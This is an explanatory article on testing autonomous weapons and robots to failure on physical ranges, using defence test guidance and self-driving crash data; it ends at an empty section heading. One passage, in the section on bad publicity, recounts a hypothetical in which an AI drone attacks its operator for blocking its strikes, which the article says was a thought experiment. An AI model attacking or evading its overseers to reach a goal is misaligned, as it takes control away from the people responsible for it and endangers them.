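# Destructive testing of autonomous weapons and robots: what trials on physical ranges can and cannot show

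## What are physical ranges, destructive tests and digital twins?

A physical range is a closed, instrumented area of land, sea or air where testers run real systems away from the public. Armed forces have long tested aircraft, missiles and vehicles on ranges, and they now also test autonomous drones, boats and ground robots, whose software makes decisions that a pilot or driver used to make. In some trials, testers increase the wind, dust or radio jamming until the machine stops doing its task or breaks, because trials that it always passes give them little idea of where it would fail. A digital twin, a simulation of one particular machine, can help them choose which trials are worth running. Most public evidence on these methods comes from US and British military testing and from self-driving cars, and much of the vocabulary is American.

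### Autonomous weapon systems and the parts that can fail

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. There is no internationally agreed definition. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that the US definition depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The US definition may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

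An operator might send a small attack drone towards a stretch of road to look for military trucks. Halfway there, enemy jamming cuts the radio link, but the drone flies on. Its camera picks up a vehicle, its software classes the vehicle as a military truck, and the drone dives and explodes. Because the software selected the target, the drone is an autonomous weapon system. If the operator had marked that particular vehicle before the link broke, the directive would class the drone as semi-autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes such an attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, some two years earlier. A swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants, though the statement that AI identified the targets comes from a Ukrainian drone maker.

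The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) divides an autonomous system's work into a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Sensors collect data, perception software interprets it, planning software selects an action, and the machine's body carries it out. People can be linked to the loop at any point, and each part can fail in its own way.

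| Part of the drone | Its job in the example | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Body (airframe, motors, battery, warhead) | Reach the truck and strike it | A cold battery runs down on the way |
| Sensors (camera, satellite navigation receiver) | Turn light and radio signals into data | Low sun washes out the camera image |
| Perception software | Work out what is there, and where | The software classes a farm tractor as a military truck |
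| Planning software | Choose a route and decide whether to strike | The software picks a dive steeper than the airframe can fly |
| Links to people | Carry orders out and reports back | An order to abort never arrives |

The parts also fail in combination. A small delay or a little noise in one step can grow into a serious error later in the loop, and the Department of Defense warns of systems that fail as a whole although every component works. In the table's example of the impossible dive, the airframe is sound and the planning software works as written, but its programmers assumed a more capable airframe. People also contribute to failures. The directive's original 2012 list of causes, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted, starts with human error and failures in human-machine interaction, ahead of malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks.

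A failure occurs when a system does not perform a required function to the required standard. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, distinguishes the failure from the underlying fault, such as wrong or missing code. A trial reveals the failure, but someone still has to find the fault, which can be slow if the drone is wrecked.

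### Verification, validation and the kinds of military test

Verification means checking whether engineers built a system to its specification, while validation means checking whether the system does what its users need, in the most realistic setting testers can achieve. The review by Chur and colleagues uses a restaurant robot as its running example, with a written requirement that the robot never exceed 0.8 metres per second. Testers verify the robot by measuring its speed against that limit, and validate it by finding out whether it helps the waiters on a busy evening.

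An autonomous machine can easily meet its specification and still not behave as intended, because nobody can write down in advance every situation it will face. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without touching any of the objects on a list. No list can include everything that might turn up in the workspace, so the arm can satisfy its specification and still knock over something that nobody thought to list.

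The US military instead sorts its tests by purpose and stage. Developmental testing takes place while the design can still change, mainly to find out how well the system works, where it falls short and why. In operational testing, troops like those who would use the system in war try a version close to the production model, under realistic conditions and against a realistic imitation of the enemy. Live-fire testing uses real munitions. Crews fire at the system to learn what damage it survives, or fire the system's own weapon at a target to learn what damage it does.

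These tests used to follow one another as separate stages. The Department of Defense now wants testing to run continuously from the first prototype until after the system enters service, because developers may update an autonomous system's software weekly or even daily, and test results for one version may not hold for later ones.

### What a range supplies

In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, reported that the American military had over 500 test and training ranges, including 23 major facilities. The network dates from the Second World War and the years after it.

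An empty field is not yet a range. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a useful inventory of what turns a place into an experiment. Their subject is any bounded test of an AI system, in simulation or under supervision in the real world, and they write it as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

In a trial of the attack drone, the drone is U, the system under test. E, the environment, consists of the terrain, the weather and the targets, which might be scrap trucks, remotely driven vehicles or decoys. B is the boundary, which on a range means fences, closed airspace and a safety zone large enough to contain a drone that flies off in the wrong direction with a full battery. C is the set of conditions the testers control, including the jammer, a transmitter that drowns out radio or satellite navigation signals. M is measurement, by radars and cameras on the ground and by telemetry,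 the data the drone radios back in flight. I is the means of intervention, A is the record left afterwards, and R is the residual risk, including whatever the trial did not represent.

A range safety officer may order a drone to land, cut its motors or destroy it, but the order may not get through if the trial attacks the drone's communications. Such a trial needs either a separate link that the jamming doesn't affect or an onboard device that can end the flight without a link, for instance when the drone crosses a set boundary.

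Singh and colleagues point out that one missing calibration file can make a complete set of force measurements useless as evidence that a robot's contact with objects is safe. Trials are also limited by the equipment that imitates the enemy, since a range can test a drone only against the jammers it has. David Tremper, a Pentagon official responsible for electronic warfare, told a workshop of the National Academies committee that the ranges lacked threat systems that testers could quickly reprogram to resemble current opponents.

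### Destructive tests and tests to failure

A destructive test is a trial in which the testers expect to damage the machine beyond use. In a test to failure, they make conditions worse until the machine stops doing its task, whether or not it is damaged. A trial can fit both definitions or only one.

If testers fly the drone through stronger and stronger artificial gusts, with no net or safety pilot, until it loses control and hits the ground, they have run a test to failure. It is also a destructive test, because they knew the drone would crash. If they instead turn up a jammer step by step until the drone can no longer find the truck, and a safety pilot then takes over and lands it, they have run a test to failure that is not destructive. The drone has failed at its task, but it can fly again the same afternoon. A test can also be destructive without being a test to failure. A crew that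 fires one shell of a known type at a parked robot will probably wreck it, but they have not made conditions worse step by step to find a limit.

Testers can repeat the jamming trial dozens of times with one drone, but every crash destroys an airframe.

### Envelopes, boundaries and twins

A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. For the drone, it might be daylight, wind of up to 12 metres per second and temperatures above −10 °C. The failure boundary is where the system goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. If p(x) is the probability that the drone completes its task under mission conditions x, the boundary is the set of conditions for which p(x) = 1/2.

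People choose the envelope and write it down, but they have to discover the boundary, which is a property of the machine. If the boundary runs inside the envelope, the drone will mostly fail in some conditions that its makers promised it could handle. Even if the boundary lies outside the envelope, some points inside may be unsafe, because p(x) may be only 0.9 well short of the boundary, and a 10% failure rate is bad for a weapon. Conditions also interact. A drone may cope with strong wind or low sun alone but fail when they occur together, so a test that varies one condition at a time can miss the nearest part of the boundary.

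A digital twin is a simulation of a particular system and its surroundings that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. While an ordinary simulation might represent a type of drone, a digital twin represents one specific drone, including its worn battery and recently replaced motor. The term is sometimes used more loosely, and Singh and colleagues also apply it to models of machines that haven't been built yet. They warn that the data connection that keeps a twin current may also give an attacker a way in.

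The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the world. Singh and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical robot that passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object. In the simulation, the gripper gave way ideally under pressure and the control computer's clock ticked perfectly evenly, unlike in real hardware.

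Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real systems, people operating simulators and fully simulated forces in one event. The live part might be a real drone over a range, the virtual part a pilot flying alongside it in a simulator, and the constructive part an enemy column with air defences that exists only in software. Testers can use this method to stage a battle too large for the range, or to include a threat too secret or dangerous to reproduce in the open. The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly simulated elements and adding people and real machines as the system matures.

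### From simulation to the field

Testers can therefore try the same software in several settings, roughly ordered by how much of the real world they contain. The more realistic settings cost more per trial. The loop of observe, orient, decide and act helps explain this order. Orienting and deciding happen entirely inside a computer, so a simulation can test them well. Observing and acting involve light, air, metal and mud, which are harder to model reliably.

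**Pure simulation** is the bottom rung. Ideally, the drone's actual decision software runs with a modelled airframe, modelled sensors and a modelled landscape. Testers can run very large numbers of missions without risk to anyone, often faster than real time, though some decision software works properly only at normal speed. Researchers favour simulation. Among the papers in the review by Chur and colleagues that deal mainly with the test environment, 43 concern simulation and 13 concern tests in the real world. These publications come mostly from civilian robotics, and the balance in military programmes may well be different. Simulations are weak on physical detail, such as friction, sensor noise and materials that bend, and a good model can take a lot of work to build. The National Academies committee cites the simulator for the F-35 fighter, which fell years behind schedule and delayed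 both the end of operational testing and the decision on the next stage of production.

The next step is **hardware on a bench**, or hardware-in-the-loop testing. Engineers connect the real flight computer, and perhaps a real camera or motor, to a simulated world. This adds real timing, so the logs show when a correct decision arrives a fifth of a second late, which can go unnoticed in simulation. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a warehouse robot's real gripper handles a real load inside a guarded cell while the rest of the warehouse is simulated. A safety relay stops the trial if the contact force exceeds the limit. Such a rig gives good evidence about how code, devices and drivers work together, but rather little about behaviour in the field.

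Testers often use **a surrogate vehicle** between bench tests and field trials. It carries the autonomy software but is cheaper than the intended vehicle, or at least better understood. The Department of Defense describes a progression for aircraft that can start with a foam hobby plane, then move to a small unmanned aircraft such as the RQ-23A TigerShark and to the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, before the software goes into the intended aircraft. Surrogates expose the software to real air and real sensor data while a crash is still affordable. Their weakness is that the final aircraft will differ in its weight, its sensors and the ways it can break.

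**A supervised field trial** of the actual system is the highest level of testing, and the only one where every part in the table above is real at once and the system faces weather, terrain, targets and jamming together. Supervisors watch throughout and can stop the trial. Testers also use the trial to check their simulations. They compare the flights with the predictions, looking at the spread of the results as well as the average, and correct the model where the predictions don't match the flights.

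## Why test an autonomous system until it fails?

Field trials are the most expensive kind of test, and running them until the machine fails costs even more. The basic reason to do so is that testers learn little from a successful trial.

### What testers learn from a pass and from a failure

Suppose the attack drone finds its truck in a wind of 8 metres per second. Testers now know that it can succeed at that wind speed, in that light and against that background. If they assume that less wind never makes the task harder, they can also expect it to succeed at 5. They still don't know whether it would fail at 9 or succeed at 12, the limit its makers promised. If they raise the wind in steps, and the drone passes at 14 but loses control at 16, they know that drone's limit on that day to within 2 metres per second, and roughly how far it exceeds the promised 12.

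A little information theory puts a number on the difference. Suppose the limit is sharp, so that the drone always passes below it and always fails above it, and the testers think before a trial that the drone will pass with probability q. On average, the result then gives them

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information about where the limit is. A trial that they are 99% sure the drone will pass is worth about 0.08 bits. A trial that could go either way is worth 1 bit, or as much as twelve of the easy ones. This measure suits a search for the limit. Anyone who wants to know how often the drone fails in ordinary weather still has to fly it in ordinary weather, and many times if failures are rare.

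The asymmetry between failures and successes is greater when testing for safety. The Department of Defense notes that it is far easier to prove that something exists than that it doesn't, and proving a system safe means proving that hazards don't exist. Even after a hundred correct strikes, testers can't rule out that the drone could mistake a tractor for a truck, while a single strike on a tractor proves that it can.

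Testing a machine until it fails also shows how it fails, which a trial where nothing goes wrong cannot do. A drone that loses satellite navigation might climb and fly home, circle until its battery is flat, or carry on and pick the wrong vehicle. The Department of Defense recommends "failure path testing", in which testers feed a system invalid inputs, cut its network connection or exhaust its memory to see whether it recovers, or at least fails predictably and safely.

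However, a test to failure finds limits only in the conditions that somebody thought to vary. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, recounts how six F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific in February 2007 lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications at the international date line, apparently because the software couldn't handle the jump in the date. No tester would have found that fault by gradually increasing the wind or the jamming.

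### Why nobody can calculate the limits of learned software

Engineers can use a wing's strength, weight and speed to estimate how strong a gust will break it, then check the estimate with a few tests. They have no such calculation for a neural network that learned to recognise trucks from photographs. The Department of Defense warns that learned components may have no underlying physics model that consistently predicts their outputs, so testers have to test the whole system extensively. They also can't predict the network's behaviour by reading its code, because the patterns it uses depend on its training data.

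The department's example is an autonomous vehicle whose vision system seems to recognise stop signs but actually responds to a certain shade of red. The vehicle could pass every trial with a real stop sign. To discover the problem, testers would have to look for failures by showing it red things that aren't stop signs.

If nobody can predict untested behaviour, however, a failure is as hard to generalise from as a pass. Testers who see the drone mistake a green tractor for a truck at 300 metres can't be sure what it would do with a blue tractor, or at 200 metres. They can reasonably assume that less wind never makes flying harder, but they have no similar rule for colours and shadows. The Department of Defense estimates that the combinations of weather, terrain, clutter and enemy action that a system might meet could easily number in the billions or trillions. The lack of a model is therefore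 a good reason to search for failures, but it also makes it doubtful that a few failures will show a clear boundary between the conditions a system can handle and those it can't.

### Losing the machine but not the crew

Test pilots have always explored limits, but cautiously. Breaking Defense lists the systematic expansion of the "envelope" of safe performance as one of the three main lessons of 120 years of military flight testing. When nobody is aboard, testers can go past the limit. They lose an airframe, but they still have the software on a computer on the ground and can load the same version into another drone the next day. Once they have found and fixed a fault, they can send the correction to every drone of the type.

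Crews may discover the failures that testers miss. Mary Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, told a conference that 36 fighter pilots died during three years of her service because of problems that testing could have detected. According to AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*, she blamed poor interaction between pilot and aircraft, misjudged workload and bad design. The figure is her recollection from a panel discussion and is not broken down by accident.

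A person on board can also end a trial before it has shown much. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed an autonomous dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation, then put it in a real aircraft with a safety pilot who could switch it off. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation led the pilots to shut off the autonomy and end the test. Wallin concludes that developers should involve operators early, since a manoeuvre that no pilot will tolerate is a real problem. But the pilots may have ended those tests well before the machine reached its limits.

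*Safe and Effective* (Wallin, CNAS, 2025) recommends that the Department of Defense broaden its test-safety policies to account for how autonomous systems differ from crewed ones. CNAS argues that the risk to human lives is different, and it wants testing to be more efficient. For example, a range might let an uncrewed aircraft continue past the point where the rules would end a crewed flight, provided that nobody is inside the safety zone. CNAS concedes that large autonomous systems still carry financial and operational risks if they fail. The recommendation is sound, but while it would remove an obstacle to testing to failure, it doesn't show that the results are worth destroying the system.

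### Cummings's evidence from self-driving cars

Armed forces rarely publish what goes wrong with their AI, so the best-known empirical argument for physical testing comes from civilian traffic. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) draws on crash reports that US law requires from companies running automated vehicles on public roads. An earlier analysis by Cummings and a colleague sorted the crashes into four groups. Her figures for each group's share of crashes are for California in 2023.

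| Group of crashes | Share | Typical case | Anticipated by developers, according to Cummings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver behind hits it | No |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | A human-driven car knocks a pedestrian into the automated car's path | No |
| Missed detections | 10% | The car runs into a pole, a gate or a flooded road | Yes |
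| Planning mistakes | 7% | The car sees a cyclist but plans a path that the cyclist can't avoid | Yes |

Nobody knows what causes the false detections. Cummings mentions some evidence that shadows contribute and suggests that low sun may too. Laser range-finders didn't help with some of the missed detections. They can't measure the depth of water and have trouble with long, thin objects.

Her main example of an unexpected action is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian at night and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her, and she fell underneath, where it had no sensors. It then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the kerb. Cummings reports that the robotaxi had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier but had sped up. In her view, such systems recognise patterns but can't imagine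 what might happen next, so they don't drive defensively when a situation is uncertain.

By her account, then, developers had foreseen the kinds of crash that made up 17% of the total, and learned of the other 83% only after they had put cars on real roads. She concludes that governments and companies that test weapons AI only in simulation may never discover its latent failures, and that simulation alone cannot make any system built from data ready for successful deployment. She wants states to pay for physical test ranges. She admits these are expensive, and suggests that partnerships with industry could share the cost and the data. Because the US government has cut its AI testing workforce, she looks to the United Nations, NATO and other interested countries to develop specific test protocols. She rejects a ban on AI in weapons as impractical, since the same technology runs household devices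 and plans routes for commercial aircraft.

### How much the crash shares prove

The largest group is called "possible" false detections because phantom braking is inferred from the fact that another vehicle hit the automated car from behind. Cummings finds the 50% share worrying because human drivers are hit from behind in only around 30% of their crashes. She takes the human figure from Goodall's *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates* (2021), which reports an even higher automated share, 73%, in an earlier set of California records.

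A share can rise, however, because other crashes have become rarer. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared crashes per mile, using 2021 to 2024 data from Waymo, the only operator that publishes enough mileage. With no driver in the car, Waymo vehicles had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often.

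The two reductions are enough to produce a share like the one that worries Cummings. If human drivers had 100 crashes, 30 of which were struck-from-behind crashes, reducing the total by 68% and the struck-from-behind crashes by 40% would leave 32 crashes, 18 of them (56%) struck from behind. The self-driving car is hit from behind less often than a human driver's car, but these crashes make up a larger share of a much smaller total. This is only an illustration, since the 30% and the two reductions come from different samples, and Cummings's data also cover Cruise. It shows that a 50% share can't establish how common phantom braking is, though it doesn't show that phantom braking is harmless.

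*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers all US operators by comparing the mix of crashes instead of the crash rate. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. Jang notes that abrupt braking would make automated cars look better on this measure than they are, because it would cause more vehicles to hit them from behind. Jang sees no sign of this bias, since automated cars were stopped at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This check isn't decisive, because a car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there may still be moving when the next car hits it.

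The reports are another weak point because the operators write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only 7. Human readers may be less easily swayed, but anyone who works out causes from these descriptions depends on the operators' account.

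Cummings's claim about what developers anticipated is also hard to check. She cites no design documents for it, and she acknowledges researchers have long known the cars' sensors and software can detect obstacles that don't exist. Perhaps the developers knew about false detections but didn't know how often other drivers would crash into a car that suddenly stopped.

Her broader point holds despite these doubts. Jang found that automated cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was about a fifth to a half as large for automated cars as for human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share. Testers who based their plan on the mistakes people make would probably spend much of their effort on the wrong tests.

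### From public roads to closed ranges

The failures in Cummings's data came to light on public roads, so they are direct evidence that developers should expose a system to real-world conditions, but only indirect evidence for building ranges. *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data*, a study of records from ordinary driving, concludes that a small set of real-road data can convey important information that contrived scenarios can't, whether testers run them in simulation or on a closed track.

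A range would probably have revealed some of these failures and not others. Shadows, low sun and standing water occur on ranges as well as streets, so testers could have seen a car brake for no reason, although they would not have seen a crash without a driver following it. Testers have to script other people's behaviour on a range. They could have staged the San Francisco accident with a dummy, but only if they had first thought of one car throwing a pedestrian in front of another.

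The road crashes also weren't tests to failure, because nobody was making the conditions steadily worse. Many happened in ordinary traffic, presumably well inside the operating envelope. Cummings's data therefore support physical testing in general, but the case for pushing a machine until it fails has to rest on the earlier arguments about what a failure reveals and what its consequences are.

Self-driving companies could learn from public roads because most of their failures were minor. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would have reported, or might have reported, only 22% of the crashes in their sample to the police. A weapon that detects something that isn't there, however, may strike a family car, so no responsible government would let an armed drone learn in traffic. The range is the nearest available substitute, with real light and weather, an inert warhead and no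 civilians.

The alternative to testing a system until it fails is to learn in war how it fails. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave this warning at the launch of the CNAS report. He said a rush to field AI ahead of China could leave troops to discover on the battlefield that their systems don't work as intended.

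Range testing is a limited substitute for experience in real use, though. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 39 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024 alone, and no weapon will accumulate anything like that on a range. For perception software, an armed force could narrow the gap by flying unarmed drones over ordinary farmland and towns and recording what they would have attacked. This would expose the software to real-world clutter without the danger of a strike. It wouldn't show what happens when a drone dives, loses its link to jamming, or meets a gust on the way down. A range is still the best place to test those.

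### Cummings's wider claims and the evidence of 2026

Cummings also argues that no company operates a truly self-driving car, because all of them rely on remote staff who interpret scenes for the car or take control of it. She therefore calls any claim that AI drives better than people false. Waymo's results now count against the practical part of her argument, because its service, with any remote help included, crashes considerably less than human drivers in the same areas.

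Teoh and colleagues, however, don't separate the software's contribution from that of remote staff. They define driverless operation as having no driver in the vehicle, and the federal data don't distinguish remote driving from remote advice. This matters more for weapons than for taxis, because a drone in a dive can't stop and wait for help as a robotaxi can, and an enemy may have jammed its link. A good safety record with remote assistance is therefore weak evidence about a machine that must operate without it.

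She describes generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, as unable to do mathematics or spatial reasoning reliably. She bases this largely on tests from 2024 and earlier, some of them on GPT-4, and those tests can't establish what current models do.

Her objection to generative AI in weapons doesn't depend entirely on the models being weak, though. She ranks uses of AI by how much harm a mistake could do and how much the outputs can vary for the same input, and she puts generative AI in weapons highest on both. A more capable model may still be unpredictable, and nobody has time to check its reasoning between the decision and the strike. If anything, better models make physical trials more urgent, because armed forces will be more tempted to use those models.

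### Cost, bystanders and bad publicity

The most obvious objection is cost. Trials are most useful at the failure boundary, where by definition the drone fails half the time. If every failure wrecks it, 40 trials there will destroy about 20 drones. An army might accept that for a small attack drone that it buys by the thousand and expects to lose anyway. For a large uncrewed aircraft with only two or three prototypes, a single crash could stop the programme for months. Destructive tests are therefore much easier to justify for cheap machines. Testers of expensive ones have good reason to prefer failures that leave the machine intact, such as losing the target under jamming.

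Testing an uncrewed system can still put people at risk. The Department of Defense points out that testers may have to run an autonomous system before they fully understand its hazards, and that tests near personnel, bystanders or valuable property are harder to make safe. A pilot whose aircraft fails will try to avoid a village beyond the range's fence, but an uncrewed aircraft that has failed may not avoid it. Testers who deliberately push one to failure therefore need a larger empty area or a more dependable way to end the flight. The relaxed safety rules that CNAS wants are reasonable for protecting the machine, but not for protecting people on the ground.

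The Department of Defense is also wary of a "fail fast" culture, in which impatient developers produce fragile solutions that fail in safety-critical ways. It makes the same complaint about "fly-fix-fly", which means repairing safety problems only after they have caused a failure. A planned test to failure can avoid this problem if the testers predict where the machine will fail, clear the area and learn from the difference between the prediction and the result. But a developer who skips the analysis and waits for crashes can easily call that testing to failure too.

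Of these objections, the risk of bad publicity is the hardest to answer with better engineering. In June 2023 newspapers around the world reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation because the operator was preventing it from destroying its targets. No such simulation had taken place, and the colonel who told the story explained that it had been a thought experiment. Wood, an ethicist of war, argues that the reaction would have been wrong even if the story had been true, because testing is meant to find such behaviour before a weapon enters service. A drone that attacked its operator would have failed its review and gone back for more work.

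Wood's main concern is that public punishment teaches developers to show fewer errors without making them better engineers. If the F-22's makers had known of the date-line fault and feared a scandal, they could have kept the aircraft away from the date line during testing and left the fault to be discovered in a war. The dispute over failed tests at the American weapons company Anduril raises the same problem.

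Wood doesn't ask for silence about failures and accepts that some are intolerable, especially those that persist in weapons already in use. The Department of Defense warns that prominent unsafe tests can undermine the confidence an autonomous system needs to be accepted. An outsider who reads that a drone crashed on a range can't tell whether the testers meant to find its limit or expected it to pass. Developers who want the public to treat failure as a normal result would do well to state before the trial what they are trying to break and under what conditions they expect it to fail.

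## How is a trial to failure designed and run?

Before a trial to failure, the testers decide which part of the mission they want to break and what will count as breaking it. They then choose which conditions to make worse, such as the level of jamming. After that, they fly the trial, find out why the machine failed, repair it and fly again.

### Splitting the mission and defining failure

"The drone failed" is too coarse a result to be of much use. A drone that never reached the road and one that reached it but dived at a tractor have both failed, and they need different repairs. The Department of Defense recommends breaking a complex mission into subtasks and giving each a measurable standard, such as accuracy or time to completion. For the attack drone, the list might look like this, with thresholds invented for illustration:

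| Function | The trial counts as a failure if the drone | Stress to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the search area | starts its search more than 200 metres from the road | Jamming of satellite navigation, wind |
| Find vehicles | passes a truck in plain view without reporting it | Low sun, dust, netting over the truck |
| Tell trucks from other vehicles | classes a tractor or bus as a military truck | Odd colours, partly hidden vehicles |
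| Obey an abort order | is still diving two seconds after the order was sent | Delayed or broken radio link |
| Strike | hits more than 2 metres from the aim point | Gusts, a chipped propeller, a weak battery |

Chur and colleagues describe a test case as having four parts, which suit a range trial well. The precondition is the state of the machine and its surroundings at the start, including the battery charge and the software version. The input is what the testers do to the machine. The expected outcome is the behaviour they agreed to call success, and the postcondition is what they check at the end. Testers should write down the expected outcome before the flight, because afterwards they may be tempted to blame a bad result on a gust of wind or a badly parked truck. They can also agree in advance on the few events that will void a trial, such as a jammer breaking down.

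Testers need to count harmless and dangerous failures separately. A drone that loses the truck and flies home has failed at its task without hurting anyone. Such failures should become steadily more likely as the jamming gets stronger. Strikes on the wrong vehicle may instead peak at moderate jamming, when the drone still flies well enough to attack something but can no longer determine its position accurately. Testers who tried only very weak and very strong jamming could miss the peak.

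### Choosing the stresses and combining them

Testers can set a jammer's power, cut a radio link or add weight to an airframe. They have to wait for low sun, which comes twice a day, and for dust and fog, which come at irregular times. A workable plan centers on the stresses they can control and uses the others when they occur.

Testers usually do best to start by raising one stress at a time while keeping the others mild. This gives a limit for each stress and makes the cause of a failure easier to find. They then hold one stress at a level the drone comfortably survives and raise another. Suppose the drone copes with jamming up to about 30 decibels at midday but only 20 when the sun is low. The two stresses interact, probably because the drone falls back on its camera when it loses satellite navigation.

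Six stresses at five levels each make 15,625 combinations, too many to fly. Failure-path testing is one way to choose among them. The Department of Defense defines a failure path as a sequence of events that could lead to an error or an undesired outcome. For the drone, one path might start with a jammer that drowns out the satellite signal. The software switches to matching camera images against a stored map, but the low sun washes out the images, the position estimate drifts, and the drone searches the wrong road and finds a bus. Testers can provoke each of these events separately and then in order. The department acknowledges that mapping every failure path is difficult in a complex system. Testers can also use simulation to search for combinations that nobody has imagined.

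### Injecting faults

Many of the events on a failure path are faults inside the machine. Waiting for a sensor to break would take too long, so testers can create the fault on purpose, which is called fault injection. The Department of Defense wants test teams to have an interface for altering sensor readings, inserting software faults and overriding control algorithms. Testers might freeze the drone's altimeter reading, shift its compass heading by 10 degrees or delay its camera feed by a third of a second. A related method, fuzz testing, feeds the software large numbers of random or malformed inputs, and most of it should be done on a bench.

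Testers can repeat an injected fault and switch it off at will, and it does no damage. But the department warns that injected faults may not capture the complexity of real environments. A failing altimeter, for instance, may alternate between right and wrong readings, which could be harder for the software to detect than a frozen value. For the faults that matter most, testers should therefore finish with physical defects, such as a loose connector or a damaged propeller.

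### Cheap aircraft with the real software

A crash costs little if the trial uses a surrogate, such as a foam aircraft that carries the drone's actual software, computer and camera. The surrogate's interfaces have to match the real drone's, so that the software receives its data in the same form and at the same rate.

A surrogate doesn't have to be smaller than the intended vehicle. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a trial of a device that automatically ends a missile's flight if the missile strays. A missile can fly only once, so the team mounted the device in a crewed NASA aircraft. On September 13, 2025, the crew deliberately flew across virtual boundaries to see whether the device would issue the command to terminate. It did so every time, and the trial cost less than half as much as similar tests by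 traditional methods.

Agte and colleagues argue that a separate, cheap test loop lets engineers find failures, redesign and test again without holding up a whole weapons programme. Their trial can't show how well this works, because the device passed every test. The trial is good evidence about cost and the device's logic, but much weaker evidence about whether the electronics would survive a missile launch, since an aircraft doesn't accelerate or shake like a missile.

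### Recording what the drone perceived and decided

Engineers need more than video to work out why a drone missed a truck. The Department of Defense recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means logging the sensor readings, the software's model of its surroundings and the steps that led to its decision. Engineers can use this log to tell whether the miss came from a coding error, a poor algorithm, too little training data or a bad sensor.

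An interceptor drone that van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) built, and describe in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, shows why the intermediate steps matter. Its detection software draws a box around the target in the camera image. A filter turns the boxes into an estimate of the target's position and speed, and a neural network uses the estimate to set the throttle and control surfaces 50 times a second. The distance to a target follows from the width of its box:

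distance = 1108 × (true width) / (width in pixels),

where 1108 is the camera's focal length in pixels. A target 2 metres wide that fills 22 pixels is about 100 metres away. But the authors note that detectors sometimes put the box around the fuselage alone and leave out the wings. If the box shrinks to 11 pixels, the estimated distance doubles to 200 metres. The network could then steer correctly for a target at 200 metres and miss the real one, and from the ground this would look like bad steering. Engineers who hadn't logged the boxes might spend weeks retraining the wrong part.

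The design also limits what a log can show. The network goes straight from the estimate to the control surfaces, so there is no written plan to record. Engineers can sometimes learn more from the network's internal signals. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical model that uses such signals to predict whether a small satellite will keep pointing where it should. On data from one orbital test, the prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. However, the satellite was turning away to protect its sensor from the approaching Sun, and such a turn may be easier to predict than a mistake.

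The record also has to survive the trial. A crash can destroy the drone's memory, and a jammer can block its telemetry. Bill D'Amico, a retired US Army and Johns Hopkins researcher interviewed in *Testing Without Being a Tester* (Barton, 2025), said that trials of AI teams may need several separate wireless networks. The machines' own network would suffer realistic jamming and dropouts, while a second, nearly perfect network would record what information each machine had, when and where. D'Amico would add one link for ordinary flight data and another for the safety system. Every link except the machines' own network needs radio frequencies that the jammer does not jam, so the testers have to plan the frequencies before they plan the flights.

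### From failure to repair

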